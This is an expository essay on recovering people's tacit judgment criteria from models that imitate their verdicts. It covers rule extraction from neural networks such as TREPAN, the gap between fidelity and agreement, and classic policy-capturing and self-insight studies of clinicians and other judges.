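# Recovering tacit human norms from models trained to imitate human judgment

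## Tacit criteria, models that imitate judges, and rules drawn from them

People often judge well without being able to state the rule they use. A tacit criterion is a consideration that regularly affects a person's verdicts, whether or not the person can state it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have tried to recover such criteria by collecting someone's verdicts on many cases, fitting a model that predicts the next verdict, and then reading explicit rules off the model. This model is called an imitation model, and it may be an equation, a neural network or a language model. The result is called an extracted rule, and it may be a set of weights, some if-then rules, a list of principles or a grading rubric.

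Such a rule may state the criteria people actually use, or it may name a shortcut, a feature that predicts the verdicts in the available data although the judges do not respond to it. It may also be an artifact of how researchers collected the cases or extracted the rule. The difference matters in practice because developers now turn expert judgment into written criteria for automated judges to apply. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) drew on several hundred hours of interviews with senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, for this purpose.

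The order of English adjectives is an everyday example. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) broadcast the writer Mark Forsyth's anecdote about the young J. R. R. Tolkien, who wrote a story about a "green great dragon". His mother told him he couldn't have one, but she didn't know why. Linguists have since proposed many rules that she might have been following, such as putting size before colour, short words before long ones, and subjective adjectives before objective ones. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best models combining these factors explain only about 71% of human preferences. On the paper's own collection of 9,396 sentences, the subjectivity rule matched the writer's order 69.3% of the time, compared with 91.7% for a language model that saw the whole sentence.

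So the imitator does better than the stated rule. But simply counting which order of the two adjectives is commoner in the model's training text gave 86.8%, and a table of counts is hardly what Tolkien's mother was trying to put into words. (Counting is not all that the model does, since Jumelet and colleagues found that its preferences extend to pairs it had never met in training.)

### Knowing and telling

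The standard account of such cases comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on the particulars while attending to the whole they make up. For example, we recognise a face at a glance, but any description we give of it would fit millions of other people.

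Polanyi also cited experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. In a related experiment, some subjects worked out what brought on the shocks and avoided them deliberately, and they then behaved differently from those who avoided them without knowing how. Trying to recover a criterion by making people conscious of it may therefore change how they judge.

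In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so. His main argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is a regress. If every intelligent act required the agent to consider a proposition first, nobody could ever begin, because considering a proposition is itself an act that one can do well or badly, and so would require considering another proposition first. His opponents, the intellectualists, reply that we can use knowledge without stopping to contemplate it. For example, a person leaving a room turns the doorknob without formulating any thought about doorknobs.

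If Ryle is right, a rule recovered from a judge's verdicts describes a skill, not something the judge has in mind. The intellectualist view allows that there is a proposition to find, which the judge holds in a practical form. Both sides can accept the more modest question of which considerations affect the verdicts.

Tacit criteria can sometimes be stated. Professional chick sexers learn to tell male from female day-old chicks by practising on live birds while experts check their answers. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a 1987 study by Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar, who gave novices about one minute of instruction on a single cue, the shape of a contour. The novices' score on 18 hard photographs rose from 60.5% to 84%. The share of the variation in the experts' judgments that the novices' answers could predict rose from 4% to 67%. The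 second increase matters more here because it suggests that the instructed novices had begun to find the same pictures easy and hard as the experts did, although it does not prove that the experts use that contour.

### From criteria to a written rule

A person applies their criteria to reach verdicts, and a model is trained to imitate those verdicts. Some procedure then extracts a rule from the model, and a reader uses the rule.

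Verdicts can misrepresent the criteria behind them because people tire, change their minds and misread instructions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a larger study that presented six choices twice in every session. If a person answers the same question in two ways, no fixed rule fits both answers, and the modeller has to decide whether one answer was a slip or the person's criteria changed. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some people asked to rate the safety of an AI system's reply had rated the whole conversation, including the user's part. A model that predicted their labels perfectly would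 learn how they judge conversations rather than replies.

The imitation model can also go wrong because it has access only to recorded cues, where a cue is any piece of information about a case that a judge could use. If the real criterion wasn't recorded, the model will use a correlated cue instead. And if two cues always occur together in the data, more data of the same kind won't show which one matters.

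Drawing a rule from the model usually means replacing something complicated with something short, which may leave out what mattered. How the rule is applied then depends on the reader. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy against "offensive language", which leaves open whether a teacher may quote such language in order to discuss it. Ryle made the general point with a story adapted from Lewis Carroll, in which a student understands the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. Giving him the rule of inference as another premise does not help, because he still has to know how to apply it. A written list of principles therefore needs an executor, such as a voting rule, a decision tree or a language model, to turn it into a verdict, and two executors may reach different verdicts from the same list.

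Some studies skip either the imitation model or the step of extracting rules from it. When the model is a simple weighted sum, the weights already are the rule. Psychologists who fitted such equations to clinicians' judgments called them paramorphic, meaning that they predict the judgments without necessarily mirroring the process behind them. Other researchers use no imitation model. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) infers criteria directly from the comments that experts write in the margins of a document, starting with a draft rubric that the researchers treat as a hypothesis and improve in rounds. By contrast, some recent work extracts rules from reward models, which developers train on human preferences between answers and then use to score and train another AI model.

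### Drawing a rule out of a network

It is easiest to see how rules can be drawn from a model in TREPAN, an early algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that leads to a verdict.

TREPAN first replaces the original labels on the training cases with the network's own answers, so that the tree will copy the network. At each branching point, it then searches for the question that best separates the cases that receive one verdict from the network from those that receive the other. A question can concern a single feature or take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"

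Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of cases as the branches lengthen. TREPAN makes more. It generates artificial cases that fit all the answers on the path so far, draws every other feature at random from the values that feature takes in the training data, and queries the network about them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial, before fixing each question. It always extends the branch *n* with the highest value of

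reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at that branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. Effort thus goes where the tree is most often wrong about the network. A branch ends when further queries show that the network almost always gives the same verdict there. Growth stops altogether at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

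Fidelity is how often an extracted rule's verdicts match those of the model it came from, and agreement is how often a model's or rule's verdicts match the human's. Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy instead of agreement because their tasks had correct answers. On a heart-disease data set, their tree matched the network on 94.1% of test cases and the true diagnosis on 81.8%. The network was right on 84.5%. A tree that a standard program grew directly from the data was right on 71.0%, so extracting a tree from the network produced a better short rule than using the data alone.

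Fidelity and agreement can pull apart. Write *h*(*x*) for the human's verdict on case *x*, *N*(*x*) for the network's and *R*(*x*) for the rule's. Following the definitions that Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives:

fidelity = 1 − P(*R*(*x*) ≠ *N*(*x*))

agreement = 1 − P(*R*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*))

Wherever the network departs from the human, the rule can match one of them but not both. A rule with perfect fidelity copies every one of the network's errors. Zhou concluded that people who want an accurate rule should ignore fidelity, and that people who want to understand the network should ignore accuracy. The two numbers are not unrelated, though, because a rule can differ from the human only where it differs from the network or the network differs from the human:

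P(*R* ≠ *h*) ≤ P(*R* ≠ *N*) + P(*N* ≠ *h*)

If the network agrees with the judge on 95% of cases and the rule agrees with the network on 90%, then the rule agrees with the judge on at least 85%. This guarantee holds only for cases like those used to measure these rates.

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted simple models to a network's behaviour around particular cases and found that the average squared error close to those cases was about twice the error over the whole neighbourhood (0.109 against 0.054). In census data, about 73% of the artificial cases that two common methods generated were physically impossible, such as cases with negative capital gains. A model can also match a network closely but predict the actual outcome less well than a model fitted directly to that outcome. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance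 costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model captured 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, while a linear model fitted directly to the costs captured 78%.

Two alternatives to sampling are looking inside the network and checking a rule against every possible input. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports that methods that look inside the network typically work only on very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that exhaustive checking is co-NP-hard once the rules may combine linear inequalities, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

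### The moderator and the new accounts

Even a flawless extraction can yield the wrong criterion. In an invented example, a moderator removes only posts that contain threats. Of 1,000 posts, 200 contain threats, all from new accounts, and another 20 posts from new accounts are harmless. Somebody trains a model to imitate the moderator's verdicts and extracts from the model the rule "remove posts from new accounts".

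| Kind of post | Number in the sample | Moderator's verdict | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, new account | 200 | remove | remove |
| Harmless, new account | 20 | keep | remove |
| Harmless, old account | 780 | keep | keep |
| Threat, old account | 0 | remove | keep |

The rule agrees with the moderator on 980 posts, or 98%. If the imitation model has also learned to judge by account age, the rule's fidelity to the imitation model is 100%. Testing on new posts from the same site would give similar figures. But on a set of 100 threats from old accounts and 100 harmless posts from new ones, the rule would be wrong about all 200 and its fidelity would still be 100%.

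The correct rule, "remove posts that contain threats", would have agreed with the moderator on all of the original 1,000 posts. The two rules therefore differ on only 20 of those posts, and a few dozen mistakes by the moderator could easily obscure the difference. If nobody recorded which posts contained threats, the correct rule could not have been a candidate. TREPAN's artificial cases would not help either. The algorithm draws features separately, so it might well generate a threat from an old account, but it would use the network to label that case. The network would output "keep", and the moderator would never see the case.

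### Tests that go beyond prediction

Four kinds of test can provide evidence that figures for agreement and fidelity do not. In a planted-rule test, researchers give the judges a rule and check whether the method recovers it from their verdicts. Oesterling and colleagues did this with two language models as annotators, instructing "Alice" to treat weapons as safe and "Bob" to treat drugs as safe. The models fitted to their labels correctly showed the difference. Such a test can expose a method that invents rules. Passing it is weaker evidence, because researchers can only plant a rule that someone can state, and a tacit criterion may not correspond to any feature on their list.

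A counterfactual test changes only the feature named in the rule and checks whether the human's verdict changes as predicted. One could settle the moderator's case quickly by showing her the same threat from an old account and seeing whether she still removes it. It is harder to change only one feature of a real text. When Oesterling and colleagues had a language model edit unsafe passages to remove the offending features, it sometimes only added a disclaimer and left the content unchanged.

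Researchers can also trace what judges look at by recording which information they open or where their eyes go. If the moderator's screen does not show the age of an account, account age cannot be her criterion, however well it predicts her decisions. Looking at something is much weaker evidence that she uses it, because people look at many things that do not affect their judgments.

Finally, one can show judges the extracted rule and ask whether they recognise it as theirs. This is easier for them than stating a rule unprompted, but they can still be wrong. Polanyi's cyclist could accept a false account of balancing as easily as a true one. The decision researchers Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson argued in 1991 that experts who get slow or unclear feedback do not find out that their stated rules are wrong. Judges may also recognise a rule as theirs without endorsing it. A moderator who learned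 that she treated new accounts more harshly might accept the finding as accurate and want to stop.

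## Equations that predict how clinicians read personality tests

Policy capturing means fitting a statistical model to one judge's verdicts to find how much weight the judge gives each cue. The psychologist Robyn Dawes recalls in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, proposed a similar method in 1923 to find out what a corn judge was thinking. Kenneth Hammond brought the method into clinical psychology in the 1950s. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes an early study in which ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots. Hammond fitted an equation to each clinician's estimates for half the patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other half. The median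 correlation between predictions and estimates was .85, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact step and 0 that they had no linear relation. The analysis also showed that some clinicians relied on signs that did not predict IQ, while others neglected signs that did.

In that study the patients had taken an IQ test, so there was a right answer. Most later studies have had none, and only describe how a judge weighs the cues. This makes the method attractive for studying values, but it also means that researchers can check the equation only against the judge.

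### A judge as a weighted sum

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, worked out what researchers could and could not learn from such an equation. He required every case to consist of the same list of cues, each a number or an ordered category. Anything consistent in the verdicts then had to come from cues the researcher had recorded. This made the task artificial, since clinicians normally also interview their patients, and Hoffman accepted that what they learn in those interviews may matter.

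The simplest model is a weighted sum:

*J* = *A*₁*X*₁ + *A*₂*X*₂ + … + *A*ₖ*X*ₖ

*J* is the judgment, each *X* is a cue, and each *A* is the weight on that cue. Multiple regression sets the weights so that the sum correlates as highly as possible with the judgments. That correlation is *R*, and *R*² is the share of the variation in the judgments that the equation accounts for.

Hoffman showed that the weights can badly misrepresent how important each cue is to the judge. Suppose that one cue correlates .40 with the judgments, and that a second cue has zero correlation with the judgments but correlates .707 with the first cue. The best-fitting weights are .80 and −.566. The second cue would get this large negative weight even if the judge had never seen it, because subtracting it removes a part of the first cue that is unrelated to the judgments.

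Hoffman therefore proposed a relative weight:

*w*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / *R*²

Here *β*ᵢ is the fitted weight of cue *i* when all the cues are on a common scale, and *r*ᵢ is that cue's correlation with the judgments. Relative weights add up to 1. In the example they are 1 and 0, as they should be. A cue gets no relative weight merely for being correlated with one that the judge used. If somebody judges intelligence from school marks and ignores the father's IQ, the father's IQ should get a relative weight of 0, even though it is correlated with the marks. But if nobody recorded the school marks, the father's IQ can get weight because of that correlation.

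Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues and rated the same profiles again several days later. For Judge 15 the weighted sum correlated .948 with the ratings, and for Judge 18 the figure was .829. Neither judge was perfectly consistent. Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated .876 with each other and Judge 18's .836. Hoffman allowed for this by dividing each correlation by the square root of the judge's consistency:

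Judge 15: .948 / √.876 = 1.01

Judge 18: .829 / √.836 = .907

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the first result means the equation captured practically everything consistent in Judge 15's ratings. For Judge 18, it left 17.7% of the consistent variation unexplained (1 − .907²), so Judge 18 was doing something regular that a weighted sum missed.

Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each had mattered. Judge 18's points came close to the relative weights, but Judge 15's were well off for three of the nine cues. Measured against the equation, Judge 15 gave the less accurate account of his own judgments, even though the equation predicted them almost perfectly. Two judges are too few to support a general conclusion, and later researchers studied this kind of self-knowledge on a larger scale.

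### Psychologist D

Hoffman's best-known case is a counselling psychologist he calls Psychologist D. D rated people's sociability from eight scales of a personality questionnaire and explained his method in a long interview. He looked for an overall pattern. For a high rating, he generally wanted at least two of three scales (exhibition, dominance and heterosexuality) to be well above average, with abasement average or low. He considered the other four scales in pairs. He lowered a high rating if deference and succorance (the wish for help and sympathy) were both extremely high, and raised it if both were extremely low. He ignored change and affiliation unless both were extreme.

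Hoffman turned this account into an equation. He entered the first four scales individually and multiplied the two scales in each pair, so that the effect of one could depend on the other. He then transformed all six quantities so that extreme scores counted for more than moderate ones, as D had said they did, and used a computer to find the best weights.

The resulting model correlated .88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scales correlated .91. D had also given both of the paired terms more importance than their fitted weights indicated. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

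The result may instead mean that Hoffman's equation was a poor translation of what D had said. D's condition that at least two of three scales be high has the same form as the queries that Craven and Shavlik's tree-growing program sends to a neural network, and none of the six terms in Hoffman's equation expresses it. A weighted sum could therefore beat the equation even if D's description was perfectly accurate. The margin was also small, and Hoffman warned against drawing conclusions about clinical psychology from "a sample of Size 1".

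### What "paramorphic" means

Even a perfect prediction would not have shown how D reached his ratings. Hoffman's example is a judge whose ratings the sum *X* + *Y* predicts with great accuracy. The formula

√(*X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*)

predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is just (*X* + *Y*)², and as long as the sum is not negative the two formulas always give the same number. One describes a person who adds. The other describes a person who squares, multiplies, adds and takes a root. Nothing in the ratings could tell a researcher which person made them.

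Hoffman took the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. When aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a paramorph. A paramorphic model of a judge is like the chemical formula, which is correct but doesn't describe the crystal's structure.

In 1964 Hammond and two colleagues wrote that clinicians' inferences were "nearly identical" to multiple regression in both function and content. Dhami and Mumpower report that more than thirty years later, Hammond listed his overemphasis on regression among his sins.

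But the square-root example is fairly harmless for someone who wants to know a judge's criteria, because both formulas imply that *X* and *Y* matter equally. The problem is serious when two formulas imply different criteria and still give nearly the same verdicts.

### When the model outdoes the judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports the most impressive result in this literature, which seems at first to show that the equations capture something real about the judge. Goldberg used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinicians. Each clinician had read the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores, and had rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.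 Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the whole profile, which a weighted sum of the scores should capture poorly.

Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's ratings without using the diagnoses, and then asked which predicted the diagnoses better, the clinician or the equation. To analyse the contest he used the lens model equation, which Hammond's group had developed from Egon Brunswik's picture of a person who perceives a hidden state of affairs through a "lens" of imperfect cues:

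*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the ratings and the actual diagnoses.
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts those ratings.
- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's fitted equation ranks patients much as the best equation would.
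- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, in the diagnoses and in the ratings. If it is above zero, the judge has picked up something true that a weighted sum cannot express.

The judge's model is itself a weighted sum, so *R*ₛ becomes 1 and the second term disappears. Its validity is therefore

*r*ₘ = *G* *R*ₑ

For the typical clinician, *G* was .68, *R*ₑ was .46, *R*ₛ was .77 and *C* was .08. The first term of the equation is .68 × .46 × .77 = .241, and the second is .08 × .89 × .64 = .045. Their sum is .286. Goldberg reports .28, and the difference comes from using rounded averages. The typical model's validity is .68 × .46, or .31.

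The model is thus slightly more accurate than the clinician it imitates. It loses the .045 that the clinician gained from something other than a weighted sum. But it applies its weights the same way every time, so it avoids the multiplication by .77 that had lowered the clinician's accuracy by .072. Psychologists call this effect bootstrapping. In Goldberg's data, 86% of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. When he built the models from only a tenth of the profiles and tested both models and clinicians on the rest, the models were still more accurate 72% of the time.

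Goldberg then averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. The averaged ratings had a validity of .35, and the model of them had a validity of only .33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, because one clinician's tiredness or distraction does not affect the other 28. *R*ₛ had risen to .89, so perfect consistency could add only .036 to validity. *C* had also risen, to .13, and the part of the judgment that the equation left out contributed .053. The model had been more valid than individual clinicians because it removed noise, but it was less valid than the averaged ratings because they had little noise left to remove. The rise in *C* also suggests that the clinicians shared some valid pattern that their individual errors had partly hidden.

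Dawes knew of one published exception to bootstrapping, a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%. Goldberg noticed that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and fitted the models again, 72% of the models predicted more accurately than the officers they were based on, so the result depended on how the researcher had prepared the cues.

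### Random weights

In 1971 Dawes offered an explanation of bootstrapping that, if correct, would make captured policies very valuable. He suggested that a judge may have valid principles but follow them poorly because of headaches, boredom, or a recent run of unusually strong applicants, and that the model keeps the principles and leaves out the lapses. The fitted equation would then be a cleaned-up statement of the judge's own criteria.

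A year later, Dawes (1972) withdrew it in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to build equations with random weights, keeping only the direction of each cue. For example, a higher score on the schizophrenia scale always counted towards psychosis. They made 10,000 such equations for each of five prediction tasks. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome. The last column gives the result on new cases for weights fitted directly to the outcomes.

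| Task | Judges | Judges' models | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis from the MMPI | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
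| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

Random weights did better than the judges' models in three of the tasks and almost as well on the MMPI. Equal weights did better than the judges' models in all five. The models' accuracy therefore did not come from the particular weights they took from the judges.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found a similar result in hiring. They used three sets of records covering 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists scored each candidate on seven dimensions, then gave an overall rating. Combining the seven scores with random positive weights, the same for every candidate, reliably predicted later job performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings did. In two of the three samples, the psychologists' accuracy fell within the range that Yu and Kuncel obtained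 by drawing new random weights for each candidate.

The explanation is that weighted sums are insensitive to their weights, provided that the signs are right. Take two cues on the same scale and compare *X* + 2*Y* with 2*X* + *Y*. These express opposite opinions about which cue matters more. If the correlation between the cues is *ρ*, the correlation between the two sums is

(4 + 5*ρ*) / (5 + 4*ρ*)

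For uncorrelated cues this is .80, the figure Dawes gives. For cues that correlate .5 it is .93. In Meehl's profiles the hypochondriasis and hysteria scales correlate .81, which would make it .98.

Dawes's table is about predicting outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies to predicting a judge's ratings. If a clinician always rates patients by *X* + 2*Y* and a researcher believes that she uses 2*X* + *Y*, the researcher is wrong about which scale she relies on more. Yet if the two scales are as closely related as those in Dawes's table, the researcher's equation would correlate .98 with her ratings, which is higher than Hoffman's figure for Judge 15. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence about how a judge weights the scales.

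Regression can still find the right weights if the judge is consistent, there are many cases, and the cues vary independently. Under those conditions, .80 is easy to tell from 1. But real judges are inconsistent and real cues tend to go together, so many sets of weights fit about equally well. A researcher can check how far the correlation drops when the weights change. It is better to show the clinician invented profiles in which hypochondriasis is high and hysteria is low, and vice versa.

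The ellipse task shows the same problem with identifying the form of a rule. Experimenters gave each ellipse a value that depended on its size, eccentricity and greyness, using the formula *ij* + *jk* + *ik*. Every term is a product, so the effect of each feature depends on the others. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three features correlated .97 with the values. A person who had learned the experimenters' rule perfectly would have looked like someone who was adding the features. Weighted sums approximate many other rules when a higher score on each cue always points in the same direction, especially when the cues contain measurement error. Dawes concluded that weighted sums are "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit data too easily.

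Dawes thought people contributed by choosing the cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. He cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but an equation that used the doctors' coded features did predict survival. The doctors' expertise seems to have been in seeing and describing what was on the slide. Policy capturing starts with features that someone has already coded as numbers, so if a judge uses tacit criteria to recognize those features, the equation won't contain them.

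### The pattern that earlier models missed

Goldberg's *C* still needed an explanation, because clinicians' departures from a weighted sum had, on average, a small positive relation to the diagnoses, and pure noise should have had none. *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)* (Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues, 2008) notes that Meehl had suspected from the start that an experienced clinician might recognise "quite complex and subtle higher-order patterns" in a profile. But when Goldberg tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used, only one had a statistically significant relation to what the best weighted sum left unexplained, no more than would be expected by chance.

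Yoav Ganzach looked for the pattern in the clinicians' ratings instead. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) he went back to Meehl's data and found that models which included the scatter of a profile fitted the ratings better than a weighted sum alone. Scatter measures how unequal a group of scores is:

*S* = √( Σ (*X*ₖ − *M*)² )

*X*ₖ is the patient's score on scale *k* in the group, and *M* is the patient's average score across those scales. Ganzach calculated the scatter once for the scales associated with psychosis and once for those associated with neurosis. Suppose one patient scores 70 on each of two psychotic scales, and another scores 90 on one and 50 on the other. Their equally weighted sums are the same, but the scatter is 0 for the first patient and about 28 for the second. The clinicians tended to see the second kind of profile as more psychotic.

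Clinicians had good reason to give the highest score extra attention. Under the diagnostic system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so a patient with clear mania counted as psychotic even without any sign of paranoia or schizophrenia.

Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, then tested whether the pattern clinicians relied on also helped predict the actual diagnoses. He added the two scatter terms to Goldberg's best weighted sum, fitted the weights on one collection of patients and predicted the diagnoses in another. The correlation rose from .44 to .46. When he swapped the two collections, it rose from .41 to .45. Staff at some hospitals had seen the MMPI results before making their diagnoses, so the diagnoses themselves might have reflected clinicians' habits in reading the test. But the pattern also held among 300 patients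 diagnosed without the test, and if anything it was stronger there. Clinicians who gave more weight to scatter also scored higher on Goldberg's *C*, with which their weights on the two scatter terms, taken together, correlated .62.

This is fairly good evidence of a tacit criterion. A study of the clinicians' verdicts found a regularity that their commonly used rules had missed, and it made sense and held up against diagnoses that had not been used to fit it. The finding also changes how to read the case of Psychologist D. A weighted sum had outperformed one attempt to write down a pattern, but that result cannot show that the judge was only adding up scores. Ganzach argues that earlier searches for patterns failed because they lacked good nonlinear models.

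The gains in prediction were small, however, and they come from one dataset about one diagnostic question. Hoffman's warning also applies to scatter, since presumably no clinician was taking the square root of a sum of squares, and "go mainly by the highest psychotic scale" would produce much the same ratings. A third pattern that Ganzach found in the ratings, in how the clinicians combined the psychotic scales with the neurotic ones, was not valid, because it had no counterpart in the diagnoses.

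In *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (2000), Ganzach also found that the clinicians gave signs of pathology more weight than the diagnoses justified. Expert psychologists leaned towards the more pathological information more than novices did. *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) attributes this to the experts' professional socialisation. A faithful model of an expert would reproduce that habit along with the useful one.

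## Whether people can state or recognise their own criteria

Psychologists have reported both good and poor self-knowledge, partly because they differed in how they asked people about their criteria and what they compared the answers with. Nobody would have needed to fit equations to the clinicians' ratings if the clinicians could have said how they weighed the scales. But they would need some insight into their own judgment for it to be useful to show them an extracted rule and ask whether it was theirs.

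### Identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against self-knowledge. In one experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected it, nearly everyone said no.

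Nisbett and Bellows tested where such explanations come from. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings. The table gives correlations.

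| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked what caused a judgment work out a plausible cause, much as a stranger would, rather than recalling the actual one. The readers were right about intelligence because their culture has clear ideas about what shows it, and the outsiders were right too (a correlation of .98). Polanyi had written that we know more than we can tell, and Nisbett and Wilson added that "we sometimes tell more than we can know." However, the correlations compare group averages over only five facts, so they don't show how well any individual reader knew what had influenced her judgment.

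On this view, a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard to policy capturing, where the weights that clinicians and stockbrokers state usually bear some relation to the weights fitted to their judgments. These professionals may just remember what they learned to look for in training. A researcher should therefore check whether a stockbroker's stated weights match his fitted weights any better than the weights he would attribute to a colleague do.

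Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, give another possible explanation of the stockings result, taken from earlier critics. People usually inspect a row like this from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and switches if the new pair is no worse. If the pairs are identical, she will end up with the last one. Her criterion is quality, just as she says, and position affects only the order in which she looks. The interviewers didn't ask whether she was comparing the pairs in sequence, which they would have needed to do to show that she was unaware of her own rule.

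A model fitted to the shoppers' choices would yield the rule "prefer the pair on the right", which predicts well as long as the pairs are identical. But this rule is a shortcut, and if Newell and Shanks are right, the shoppers who denied it were correct. An extracted rule may therefore be wrong when a judge rejects it, even if it predicts the judge's choices well.

### Picking out one's own policy

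Most policy-capturing studies have tested self-knowledge as Hoffman did, by asking judges to state how much each cue mattered. The answers often match the fitted weights poorly. Newell and Shanks cite a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the correlation was only .34.

Reilly and Doherty used a recognition test instead, in a 1989 study and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). They fitted an equation to each student's judgments of hypothetical cases and turned the weights into a profile showing how much each cue counted. The student then tried to find their own profile in an array that included other people's. Reilly and Doherty reported an "astonishing degree of insight". Yet the same students' stated weights matched the fitted ones no better than those of judges in earlier studies. In almost every case, the fitted weights also predicted a student's further judgments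 better than the stated weights did.

Recognising weights is easier than stating them, partly because a student states hers only once, after a long series of cases, whereas the equation draws on every case. She may also know that one cue dominated her judgments but not whether it deserves 40 points or 60. When shown the profiles, she only has to pick the one that fits best. But she could do that by knowing one unusual thing about herself, such as that she ignored a cue everyone else used, and not notice that the rest of the profile was wrong. Success therefore shows that she knows something that distinguishes her policy from other people's, but it doesn't confirm every weight in it.

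Some students had recognised their stated policies by remembering particular numbers they had given. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes a test in which this was less likely. British family doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues. Ten months later, 32 of the doctors looked at 12 bar charts, one showing their own fitted policy and 11 showing colleagues', and picked the three that seemed closest to their own policy. They did the same with charts of stated policies. The doctors' picks included their own chart 48% of the time for fitted policies and 50% for stated ones, compared with 25% expected by chance.

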